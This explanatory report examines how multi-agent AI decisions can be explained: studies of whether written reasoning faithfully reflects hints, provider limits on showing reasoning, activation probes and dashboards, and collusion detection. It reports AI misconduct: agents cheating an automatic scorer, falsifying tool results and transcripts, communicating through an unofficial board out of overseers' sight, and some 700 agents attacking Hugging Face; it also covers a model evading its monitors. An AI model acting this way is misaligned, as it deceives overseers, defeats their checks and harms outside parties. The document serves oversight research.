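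Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions about academic subjects. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a text hint changed the answer.

| Model | Answer depends on the hint, according to the reasoning | Keywords first, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Chen and colleagues, 2025* | | |
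| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | – |
| *Young, 2026* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
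| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests and its rate nearly doubled, so the higher rates in Young's test are weak evidence that models have become much more faithful since 2025. Young gives three likely reasons for the increase: his hints were more explicit, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and his classifier accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Comparisons within Young's test are safer. The newer DeepSeek model scored higher than the older one, and Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the older QwQ-32B. Model size made little difference. Young tested no closed commercial models, so his test gives no newer figure for Claude than the earlier 25%.

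The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the middle column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. For the right-hand column, a program first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and accepted any match, and three other models judged the remaining cases. On hints from a supposed expert, the keyword method rated 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated only 53.9% as faithful. The two methods agreed on these cases barely more often than they would by chance. Much of the difference probably comes from texts in which the model mentions the professor, says it will check independently and then reaches the professor's answer. Young did not compare either method with human labels, so neither column can be taken as the true rate.

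Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to an expert (53.9%) or to an answer the model had supposedly given before (35.5%), and highest for hints that offered improper access to an answer key (79.4%). The low rates matter for multi-agent systems because an agent constantly receives other agents' conclusions and its own earlier ones. The policy agent in the refund run had little other information. Exam questions are very different from complaints handling, but the results suggest that the panel may omit the influence of such conclusions.

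Helpful influences may be even harder to see. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A company would learn little from such reasoning about why its agents usually get things right.

A reader also cannot judge the faithfulness of reasoning by its length. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. Young found no consistent relationship across 12 models. The model with the longest texts ranked tenth for faithfulness, and the model with the second-shortest texts ranked second.

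### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The hint experiment is weaker evidence against the panel than it first appears, because a model needs no reasoning to copy an answer from a hint. Korbak and colleagues, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, distinguish between a model's propensity to think out loud and the necessity of doing so. A model may write out its reasoning from habit on easy tasks, but it cannot solve hard ones without writing.

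Some tasks require a model to write down intermediate results because of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. For each token, information passes through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. If one pass allows 10 calculations that build on each other and a task requires 35, the model needs at least four passes and must write down at least three intermediate results. Because models learn from human text, they tend to use words in their ordinary meanings, and people can usually understand what they write.

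*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments that support this argument for sufficiently difficult tasks. It also proposes two measures that a language model can estimate with little compute: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A dashboard could calculate both, but neither would show whether the reasoning is faithful. A clear and complete argument from the damage rule to €80 would score high on both measures even if the customer's gold status had been the deciding factor.

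The necessity argument also covers only part of the reasoning. To settle a complaint about four items, two discount codes and a partial delivery, the policy agent may have to write out its arithmetic, and this text is probably a good guide to how it reached the amount. But the agent may not need to write anything out to decide to accept the customer's story.

Much of the work at a complaints desk is easy in this sense. Google's developer guide for the Gemini models lists classifying an email among the tasks that do not require thinking, and the intake agent performs a similar task when it files a complaint as "damaged". The refund error began at that step. The panel is therefore likely to be less informative on routine cases, which make up most of the volume, than on difficult ones.

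### Evidence of trouble and evidence of safety

Reasoning can also be useful without being completely faithful. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a particular property of the agent's behaviour, usually misconduct. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If the retailer read the second sentence, it would know to stop the payment at once, even if the sentence left out several other factors.

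Reasoning without such a sentence is much weaker evidence. Suppose customer status improperly influences 100 of 1,000 refunds, and the reasoning mentions it in 25% of those cases. The panel reveals 25 affected refunds, but 75 of the remaining 975 are also affected. That is 7.7%, not much lower than the 10% among all refunds. If the reasoning mentions the status in 75% of cases, 25 of the remaining 925 refunds are affected, or 2.7%. A retailer can use the panel to find refunds to review at either rate, but neither rate justifies skipping review of the rest.

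Korbak and colleagues also warn that written reasoning may not stay monitorable. Longer training on final answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it less honest about how the model reached its answer. New architectures could let models reason more without writing it down.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in tests designed to make it try. The company considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and it wants to develop ways of auditing models that do not depend on their reasoning.

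The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the model's system card, a longer safety document, calls the decrease "substantial". The card also rates Astra's monitorability significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol's for most output lengths, so the decrease is probably not just because Astra writes less. According to the passage that *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes, the standard tests measure how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the reasoning contains. They do not measure how well it explains an ordinary refund. Still, a company that switches to a newer model cannot assume that its "why" panel will stay as informative.

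Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers more than once before the model writes the next token. In the example above, two loops would allow 20 dependent calculations per token instead of 10, so the model would have to write down one intermediate result instead of three. The safety experts whom Fortune cites feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper with Korbak.

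### What customers actually receive

The case for monitoring depends on someone being able to read the original reasoning. OpenAI can read its own models' reasoning, and it automatically monitors all of Astra's work with tools. A retailer that rents a model can usually see much less of the model's reasoning.

| Model | Original reasoning | Summary | If the customer changes no settings |
|---|---|---|---|
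| OpenAI's hosted models | No | On request, where the model supports it | No reasoning text |
| Anthropic's newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 | No | On request | An empty field |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | No | Yes, once thinking is on | No thinking |
| Google's Gemini 3 and 2.5 | No | On request | Final output only |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | Yes | Not needed | Depends on who runs the model |

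An empty reasoning panel can mean that the model wrote no reasoning, that the provider withheld it, or that a programmer never switched the summary on. OpenAI requires some customers to verify their organisation before they can receive summaries, according to its guide to reasoning models. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on behalf of the company confirmed that the older o3 models sometimes left out the summary even when a customer asked for it, particularly when the request included tools, which agents almost always use. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude may skip thinking altogether on a simple request.

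Open-weight models are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host these models to return the original reasoning unless the customer opts out. A retailer that wants to see this reasoning could use a hosted open-weight model or run one itself, though it may have to accept a less capable model.

Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for withholding the text, and OpenAI describes some of its restrictions as safeguards against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Korbak and colleagues say that if customers could read all the reasoning, developers would come under pressure to train it to look harmless, which would make it less useful for detecting misconduct. They don't recommend for or against publishing it. Publishing the text might help the retailer understand today's refund but make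 the text a less reliable record of later decisions.

### A summary of an approximation

A summary puts a second approximation between the decision and the reader. The written reasoning may omit the factor that mattered, and the summary may omit it even if the reasoning included it. The chance that the factor reaches the panel is

P(in the summary) = P(in the reasoning) × P(kept in the summary, if in the reasoning).

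If the reasoning mentions the factor in 70% of cases and the summary keeps it in 80% of those, the panel shows it in 56% of all cases. The 70% is close to Young's average, but the 80% is made up for the example. Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but doesn't give a rate. What counts as a key idea also depends on the reader. The summariser might drop as a detail a passing remark that no category fits a late parcel, even though that would be the most useful sentence in the refund run.

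With Claude, a different model writes the summary, and the agent never receives it. Summaries are usually written in the first person, which makes it hard to tell that they aren't the agent's own words. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary includes a plan to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single plain sentence. A reader who takes the summary for the model's own words might look for why it changed its mind, when the plan may have been a minor aside in the reasoning or the summariser's exaggeration.

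The hidden reasoning can also affect the agent's later steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all return the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back so that the model can continue from it. The company responsible for the agent then cannot read part of the agent's input, even if it logs every message. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes a piece of earlier reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. An engineer who corrects an early tool result and reruns the agent with the later steps kept may therefore change both the result and the reasoning available to the model.

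A dashboard could instead prompt the agent to justify its decision in an ordinary message, much as the DiLLS tool prompts agents about their plans. Some of Anthropic's newer models may refuse a request for their internal reasoning, and any justification an agent does give is likely to reveal less than the reasoning would. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but part of it may simply be because the models were told to select one answer and were not asked what had influenced them.

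### Several reasons for one outcome

The gap between reasoning and answer matters more when several agents work together, because agents normally pass on only their answers. The intake agent might write in its reasoning that the parcel was late and that "damaged" is merely the closest category. If its message contains only "arrived damaged", the policy agent does not receive that explanation.

Even if every agent's written reasoning is complete and faithful, it may not explain the joint outcome. In the refund run, each agent could give a true reason for its own step, but the overpayment also depended on the list of categories and on the workflow. No agent chose the list or the workflow, so neither may appear in any agent's reasons.

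The problem is sharper when agents vote. Suppose the retailer pays a refund only if the goods were damaged and the customer complained within 14 days. Three agents examine a claim and vote on the refund.

| Agent | Damaged? | Within 14 days? | Vote on the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The agents refuse the refund by two votes to one, although a majority finds that the goods were damaged and a different majority finds that the complaint was on time. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An explanation that combined the majority findings would give two reasons to pay alongside a decision to refuse. Quoting agent B instead would give the customer a reason that the other two agents rejected.

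The outcome depended on the retailer's decision to have the agents vote on the refund instead of on each of the two facts. If the same three agents had voted on each fact, with the same reasoning, the retailer would have paid the refund. The dashboard can show this part of the explanation without relying on any agent's account, because the voting rule is in the workflow's code.

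## Showing a model's internal state to ordinary users

The customer's gold status may have influenced the €80 refund without appearing in the policy agent's written reasoning. If it did, it must have changed the model's activations, which are internal numbers that researchers can partly read. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that uses such readings to show chatbot users, during the conversation, how the model has classified them by age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. TalkTuner covers one chatbot and no agents, but an agent's model also has activations.

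### How a linear probe works

TalkTuner ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. At every layer, this model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe is a small formula that turns such a list into a probability. Chen and colleagues trained their probes in four steps:

1. They had two language models write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and a made-up user, such as an adolescent or a person with a college degree. Each conversation therefore came with a label.
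2. After the user's last message they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on), ran the text through LLaMa2Chat and saved the activations at the last token.
3. For each category, they fitted a set of weights that separates it from the other categories. Age has four categories, so it needs four probes.
4. They tested the probes on the 20% of conversations that they had held back.

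The formula is

p = σ(θ · x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)),

where x is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The product θ · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If x had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, the sum would be 2.5 and p would be 0.92. Training adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for conversations with an adolescent, for example, and close to 0 for the rest. A penalty on large weights makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.

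The dashboard shows the leading category for each attribute as a bar with a percentage, and the user can click to see the other categories. At the start of a conversation, every attribute reads "unknown". A category shown at 92% will be correct 92 times in 100 only if the probe is well calibrated for real users.

The labels also limit what the bars can show. Chen and colleagues first included a non-binary category for gender but removed it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The remaining categories probably contain stereotypes as well, because a language model generating "a male user" has to include cues that make him recognisable.

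### Changing the value

An arrow beside the bar lets the user set an attribute to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then writes its answer again. To do this, the program changes the activations themselves:

x_new = x + N · v.

Here v is a direction in activation space, taken from the weights of a probe, and N is the strength of the change. Chen and colleagues set N to 8, applied the change in ten middle and later layers, and repeated it until the answer was complete.

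They tested this with 30 questions per attribute. The model answered each question twice, for example once with the user set to "female" and once with "male", and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its setting. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probes behind the bars | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Answers matched, using those probes to change the value | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
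| Answers matched, using separate "control" probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were trained on activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence about age or gender. They were slightly worse at reading an attribute but better at changing it, so TalkTuner uses them for its arrows and the other probes for its bars.

Some effects were surprising. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

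### What 19 users understood, liked and disliked

Chen and colleagues recruited 11 women and 8 men, mostly students and researchers, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The participants used a plain version of the chatbot, one with the bars, and one with both the bars and the arrows.

After six turns, the bars matched participants' self-reported age, gender and education in 78% of cases. This is well below the accuracy on artificial conversations, but the two figures measure different things. A mismatch can mean that the probe was wrong about the model's internal state or that the model was wrong about the person. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the bar showed "female". The bar was wrong about him, but it apparently showed correctly why he got those suggestions, which is more useful in a dashboard. Averaged over all turns, the bars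 were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Several participants had not known that a chatbot has an internal model of its user. Seven said that the dashboard made the system more transparent, and nearly half found biased answers by using the arrows. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, lowered his socioeconomic status on the dashboard and received an eight-day plan. Three found that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the bars (6.1 out of 7) and to use the arrows (6.0).

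Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. A woman who got better answers as a "man" said this made her sad. Another participant pointed out that a poor user might have to mark themselves as poor to correct the display. Most of those who felt uneasy about the guesses would presumably feel no better if the chatbot made the guesses without showing them, and one participant said she would rather see and adjust them.

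Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it classified them. This is a risky way to judge a chatbot, since it can classify a person correctly and still give them false information about flights. The study used interviews and questionnaires to assess what people understood, but did not test whether the dashboard helped them predict the chatbot's answers.

### Why an edit is stronger evidence than a reading

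A probe can find information that the model never uses. The gold status is in the policy agent's input, so a probe could probably detect it in the activations even if it had no effect on the refund. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. If changing an activation changes the answer, however, the activation was more than a record of a decision made elsewhere.

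The edits in TalkTuner pass this test, but they leave three gaps. First, the arrows and the bars use different probes, so a successful edit with an arrow confirms the bar's reading only indirectly. The success rates for the bars' own probes are more relevant, and they are lower. Second, a large push in ten layers shows that the attribute can change an answer, but not how much it contributed to the answer the user first received. Third, the direction for "low socioeconomic status" may also include other features, such as youth or simple language. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attributes were independent and list this assumption as a limitation.

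An easier way to test the gold status is to rerun the policy agent without it, which requires no access to activations. Editing activations is worth the effort for inferences that are not stated in the input, such as a guess from the customer's spelling that she will not complain again.

### Later displays for chatbot users

TalkTuner's model is now several generations old, and researchers have tested later prototypes on more people. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people designing their own chatbot saw a forecast of its personality, calculated from the model's activations. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, as measured by those activations. The display increased their trust but did not change how they revised their designs, so the extra trust is hard to count as a benefit.

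The same researchers then moved the display into the conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a round chart shows six traits, including toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It updates after each user message, before the chatbot starts its answer. Each score is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²,

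where a is the activation at the end of the user's message and v is the average activation when the model shows the trait minus the average when it shows the opposite. A message below the user's text names the trait that has changed most.

The study randomly assigned 246 people to a live chart, a fixed chart or no chart, and asked them to rate the chatbot's traits. Both charts improved the ratings by roughly a third of a standard deviation, and the live chart did better than the fixed one. But Karny and colleagues marked the ratings against the same scores that the charts displayed, so participants could do well by remembering the chart even if it misdescribed the chatbot's behaviour. Separate evidence supports the scores, which closely followed the trait levels requested in artificial instructions. In simulated conversations that the researchers ran before the study, user messages designed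 to provoke sycophancy raised the ordinary assistant's score by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy.

*PatchLens* (2026) goes further and lets people without technical training edit a model's activations in a web browser. They can then use their own prompts to check both what the model represents and what it uses.

### Probes in a deployed system

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs probes in the public version of Gemini to detect requests whose answers would help with cyberattacks. A high probe score can trigger a safeguard, so the purpose is to stop misuse, not to explain Gemini's answers to its users.

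Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only added expense. Google's best probes were about as accurate as a language model reading the same requests, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved when a language model checked the roughly 8% of requests on which the probe was uncertain, although the error bars were wide.

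Simple probes could miss attacks in long inputs, which matters for agents because their histories grow with every step. Such a probe averages its score over all tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score 10 each and everything else scores 0. In a text of 200 tokens the average is 1, but in one of 20,000 tokens it is 0.01, and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues solved much of this by using the highest-scoring token or short passage instead of the average. Their probes still did little against attackers who kept adapting their requests.

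High test scores can also be misleading. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 that did not necessarily identify malicious content. For example, if all the manipulated runs in a test are longer than the harmless ones, a probe that measures length will score well on that test but flag long, harmless runs by mistake.

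### Turning activations into words

A probe measures only what its designers chose in advance. Newer methods produce text instead. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. An overseer could ask such an oracle whether the policy agent represents the customer as wealthy. A "no" would be weak evidence, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

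*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, so nobody has to supply labels. The descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation, much like TalkTuner's bars.

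Anthropic used this method when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. But the descriptions also contain false statements about the text the model has read, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these do not become rarer with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the difference to edit the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time.

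In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an activation affects the model's final layer, now and at later tokens, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the activation at the layer of interest. Multiplying a new activation by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its words, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce at some point.

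For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The lens therefore allows the same kind of test as TalkTuner's arrows, but doesn't require a set of labelled conversations. When Claude read search results containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate it, the list included "injection" and "fake".

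A list of single words might contain "late", "damaged" and "false" without showing whether "false" applies to "late" or to "damaged". Some lists make no sense to a human reader. Routine work may not appear at all. When the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens reads, Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Filing a complaint under "damaged" is a similar task, so the intake agent's mistake might not appear in the list. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts for review, but they do not consider it sufficient for monitoring a model.

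### What several agents would require

To use any of these methods on its three agents, the retailer would need each model's activations. Providers of closed models can read the activations, but their customers receive only text. For this reason, Chen and colleagues and Karny and colleagues had to use open-weight models, and Anthropic offers its public demonstration of the lens only on open-weight models. The retailer could run such models itself. A provider could also calculate a score and return it with the answer without releasing the activations, but the retailer could not check the score. If only one of the three agents runs on an open model, the dashboard has to mark the other two "not measured", because an empty panel could look like an all-clear.

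Each model also needs its own probes, because the same position in the list of activations means something different in another model. Measuring five properties in each of three models requires 15 probes, and the retailer would have to test or retrain the affected probes whenever it replaced a model.

The labels are a harder problem. Suppose the dashboard is meant to show when the policy agent doubts the intake agent's message. Engineers could give the agent true and false summaries and train a probe to tell them apart, but the probe might learn to recognise false summaries even when the agent believes them. Keeping the summaries identical and telling the agent to be suspicious in half of the runs would isolate doubt better, though doubt on command may look different inside the model from doubt that arises by itself. As a further check, engineers could edit the model's internal state to strengthen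 the supposed doubt. If the agent then asks for the customer's original message more often, the probe has probably found something relevant.

Research on collusion, in which agents secretly work together against their instructions, faces this problem with labels. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to every agent in a group and combined the scores, using four open-weight models. They trained the probes on agents instructed to collude. The probes worked very well on other instructed collusion, but only partly on collusion that emerged without instructions. This work is still worth continuing because the agents mentioned their coordination in only two of one set of 229 emergent cases. Rose and colleagues also cite a follow-up by Das and colleagues in which agents knew they were being monitored. The probes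 still ranked the suspicious runs fairly well, but an alarm with a fixed threshold could miss many more of them.

A dashboard needs such a threshold, but the threshold is hard to set when the events are rare. If the policy agent doubts 100 of 10,000 messages, a probe that catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

These multi-agent studies test detectors. No published study appears to have tested a live display that shows people the internal states of several cooperating agents, and the user studies of TalkTuner and its successors each paired one person with one chatbot. Even a perfect display of doubt would not have flagged the €80 refund, because the policy agent received only the words "arrived damaged" and had no reason to doubt them.

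## Reconstructing what 1,200 agents said to each other

The policy agent approved the wrong refund because of a message it received. Explaining such a decision requires an interaction history, a record of what the agents sent to each other, in what order and with what effect. For the retailer's three agents, that history fits in four rows. In August 2026, investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a reconstruction of the interaction history of about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that should have had no contact with each other.

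In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many found each other through an improvised message board inside the company's systems and began working together to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

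### What the investigators had

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries and contained over 70,000 messages and files from the days of the incident. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and original written reasoning, and many were several million tokens long. The investigators also spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers.

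Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that, when making some editing decisions, they considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again.

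### Sorting the messages

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that the agents had split up. The investigators used text patterns to recognise the fragments and sort the remaining entries by their typical opening words, such as "ask" or "result". The counts for 7 to 13 July were as follows.

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
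| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "stop" | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |
| Unsorted entries, probably mostly file fragments | 75,169 |

These counts don't show what the agents were working on. The messages were full of abbreviations and hard to understand without knowing what the sender had been doing, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts in sections. From each section, it picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important the agent had read, and summarised them in context. The investigators matched the written messages with the read ones to get a list of messages with known senders and readers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted this list into 56 kinds of work.

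The list contained about 110,000 messages, far more than the board itself held. The investigators suspect that the model often counted messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Terra also could not reliably separate attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so Wijk and colleagues sensibly merged the two categories. As a result, their charts of the board's activity can't show how much of it was about falsifying records.

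### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the clock at t₁ and again n steps later at t₂, the estimated time of step k is

t = t₁ + (k/n) × (t₂ − t₁).

With readings at 14:00 and 14:20 and ten steps between them, the third step is timestamped 14:06. But if the first step took 15 minutes, the third happened after 14:15.

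To test the method, the researchers hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one.

Errors of this size matter for working out who influenced whom. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool results before the agent whose announcement made the idea popular. They may have had the idea independently without spreading it, or their estimated times may be wrong.

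### Tracing messages and assignments

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators had an analysis agent try to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, since one miss in 100 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%.

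An earlier version of this check had shown how incomplete the material was. On the first two visits, the investigators had at most about 285 selected transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a phase of some project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on the third visit, when they had some 1,200 more transcripts. The name usually referred to the agent that coordinated much of the cheating.

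This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. The investigators sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received an assignment that came from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. That is 30%, but with such a small sample the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. The agents may not have carried out the assignments they received.

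### Errors in the analysis

The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves. Their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages about the rest, which the investigators could only spot-check. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The investigators expect that most of the 351 messages categorised as being about the scorer's behaviour are false positives.

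The summaries were also biased. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An LLM judge on a dashboard can make the same mistakes, and a company is unlikely to have three researchers checking the judge's work.

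### Contact outside the approved channels

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. A dashboard that based its connections between agents on this tool would have shown the agents on the board as unconnected while they exchanged thousands of messages.

The transcripts contain most of the necessary data, including the actions agents took to write their messages. On a dashboard, these actions would have looked like calls to an internal service. The missing information was that one agent was reading what another had written. Ordinary traces have the same gap when agents share files.

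The history was still incomplete even with this board. Some of the agents had set up another board about five hours earlier, and agents also exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the internal service that hosted it. The investigators did not check this estimate carefully, though their own results are consistent with it. The estimate also excludes contact outside that service, which their searches of the transcripts suggest was a small minority. They could search for this contact only because the transcripts covered everything the agents did, not just their official messages.

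### Projects that no single trace shows

Some of the agents' experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent proposed such an experiment, and the coordinator later revived the idea and put other agents in charge of it. Those agents recruited others that had little computing budget left. About half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare, and after it submitted its work, new information about the scorer appeared on the board.

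The volunteer's trace alone would show an agent that received some advice, made unusual preparations and finished. Seeing the project requires combining the traces of the agent that had the idea, the coordinator, the recruiters and the helpers. A dashboard that evaluates each agent separately might record the volunteer as an ordinary failure.

Counting events across agents can sometimes hint at what happened. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned the others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the preceding five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

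An agent's own account may not help, because the agent doesn't see the whole history. The agent that posted the board's first message later wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. But its own message had apparently prompted many of them to join in. If someone had used a tool like DiLLS to ask this agent how the collaboration began, the agent might have given a sincere but wrong answer.

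### Records that agents can falsify

Agents falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators evaluated. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should return "REAL" after a pause, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests like this one. The true share is probably higher, because their search missed some known cases and more skilful falsifications would be harder to find. In their reasoning, the agents aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

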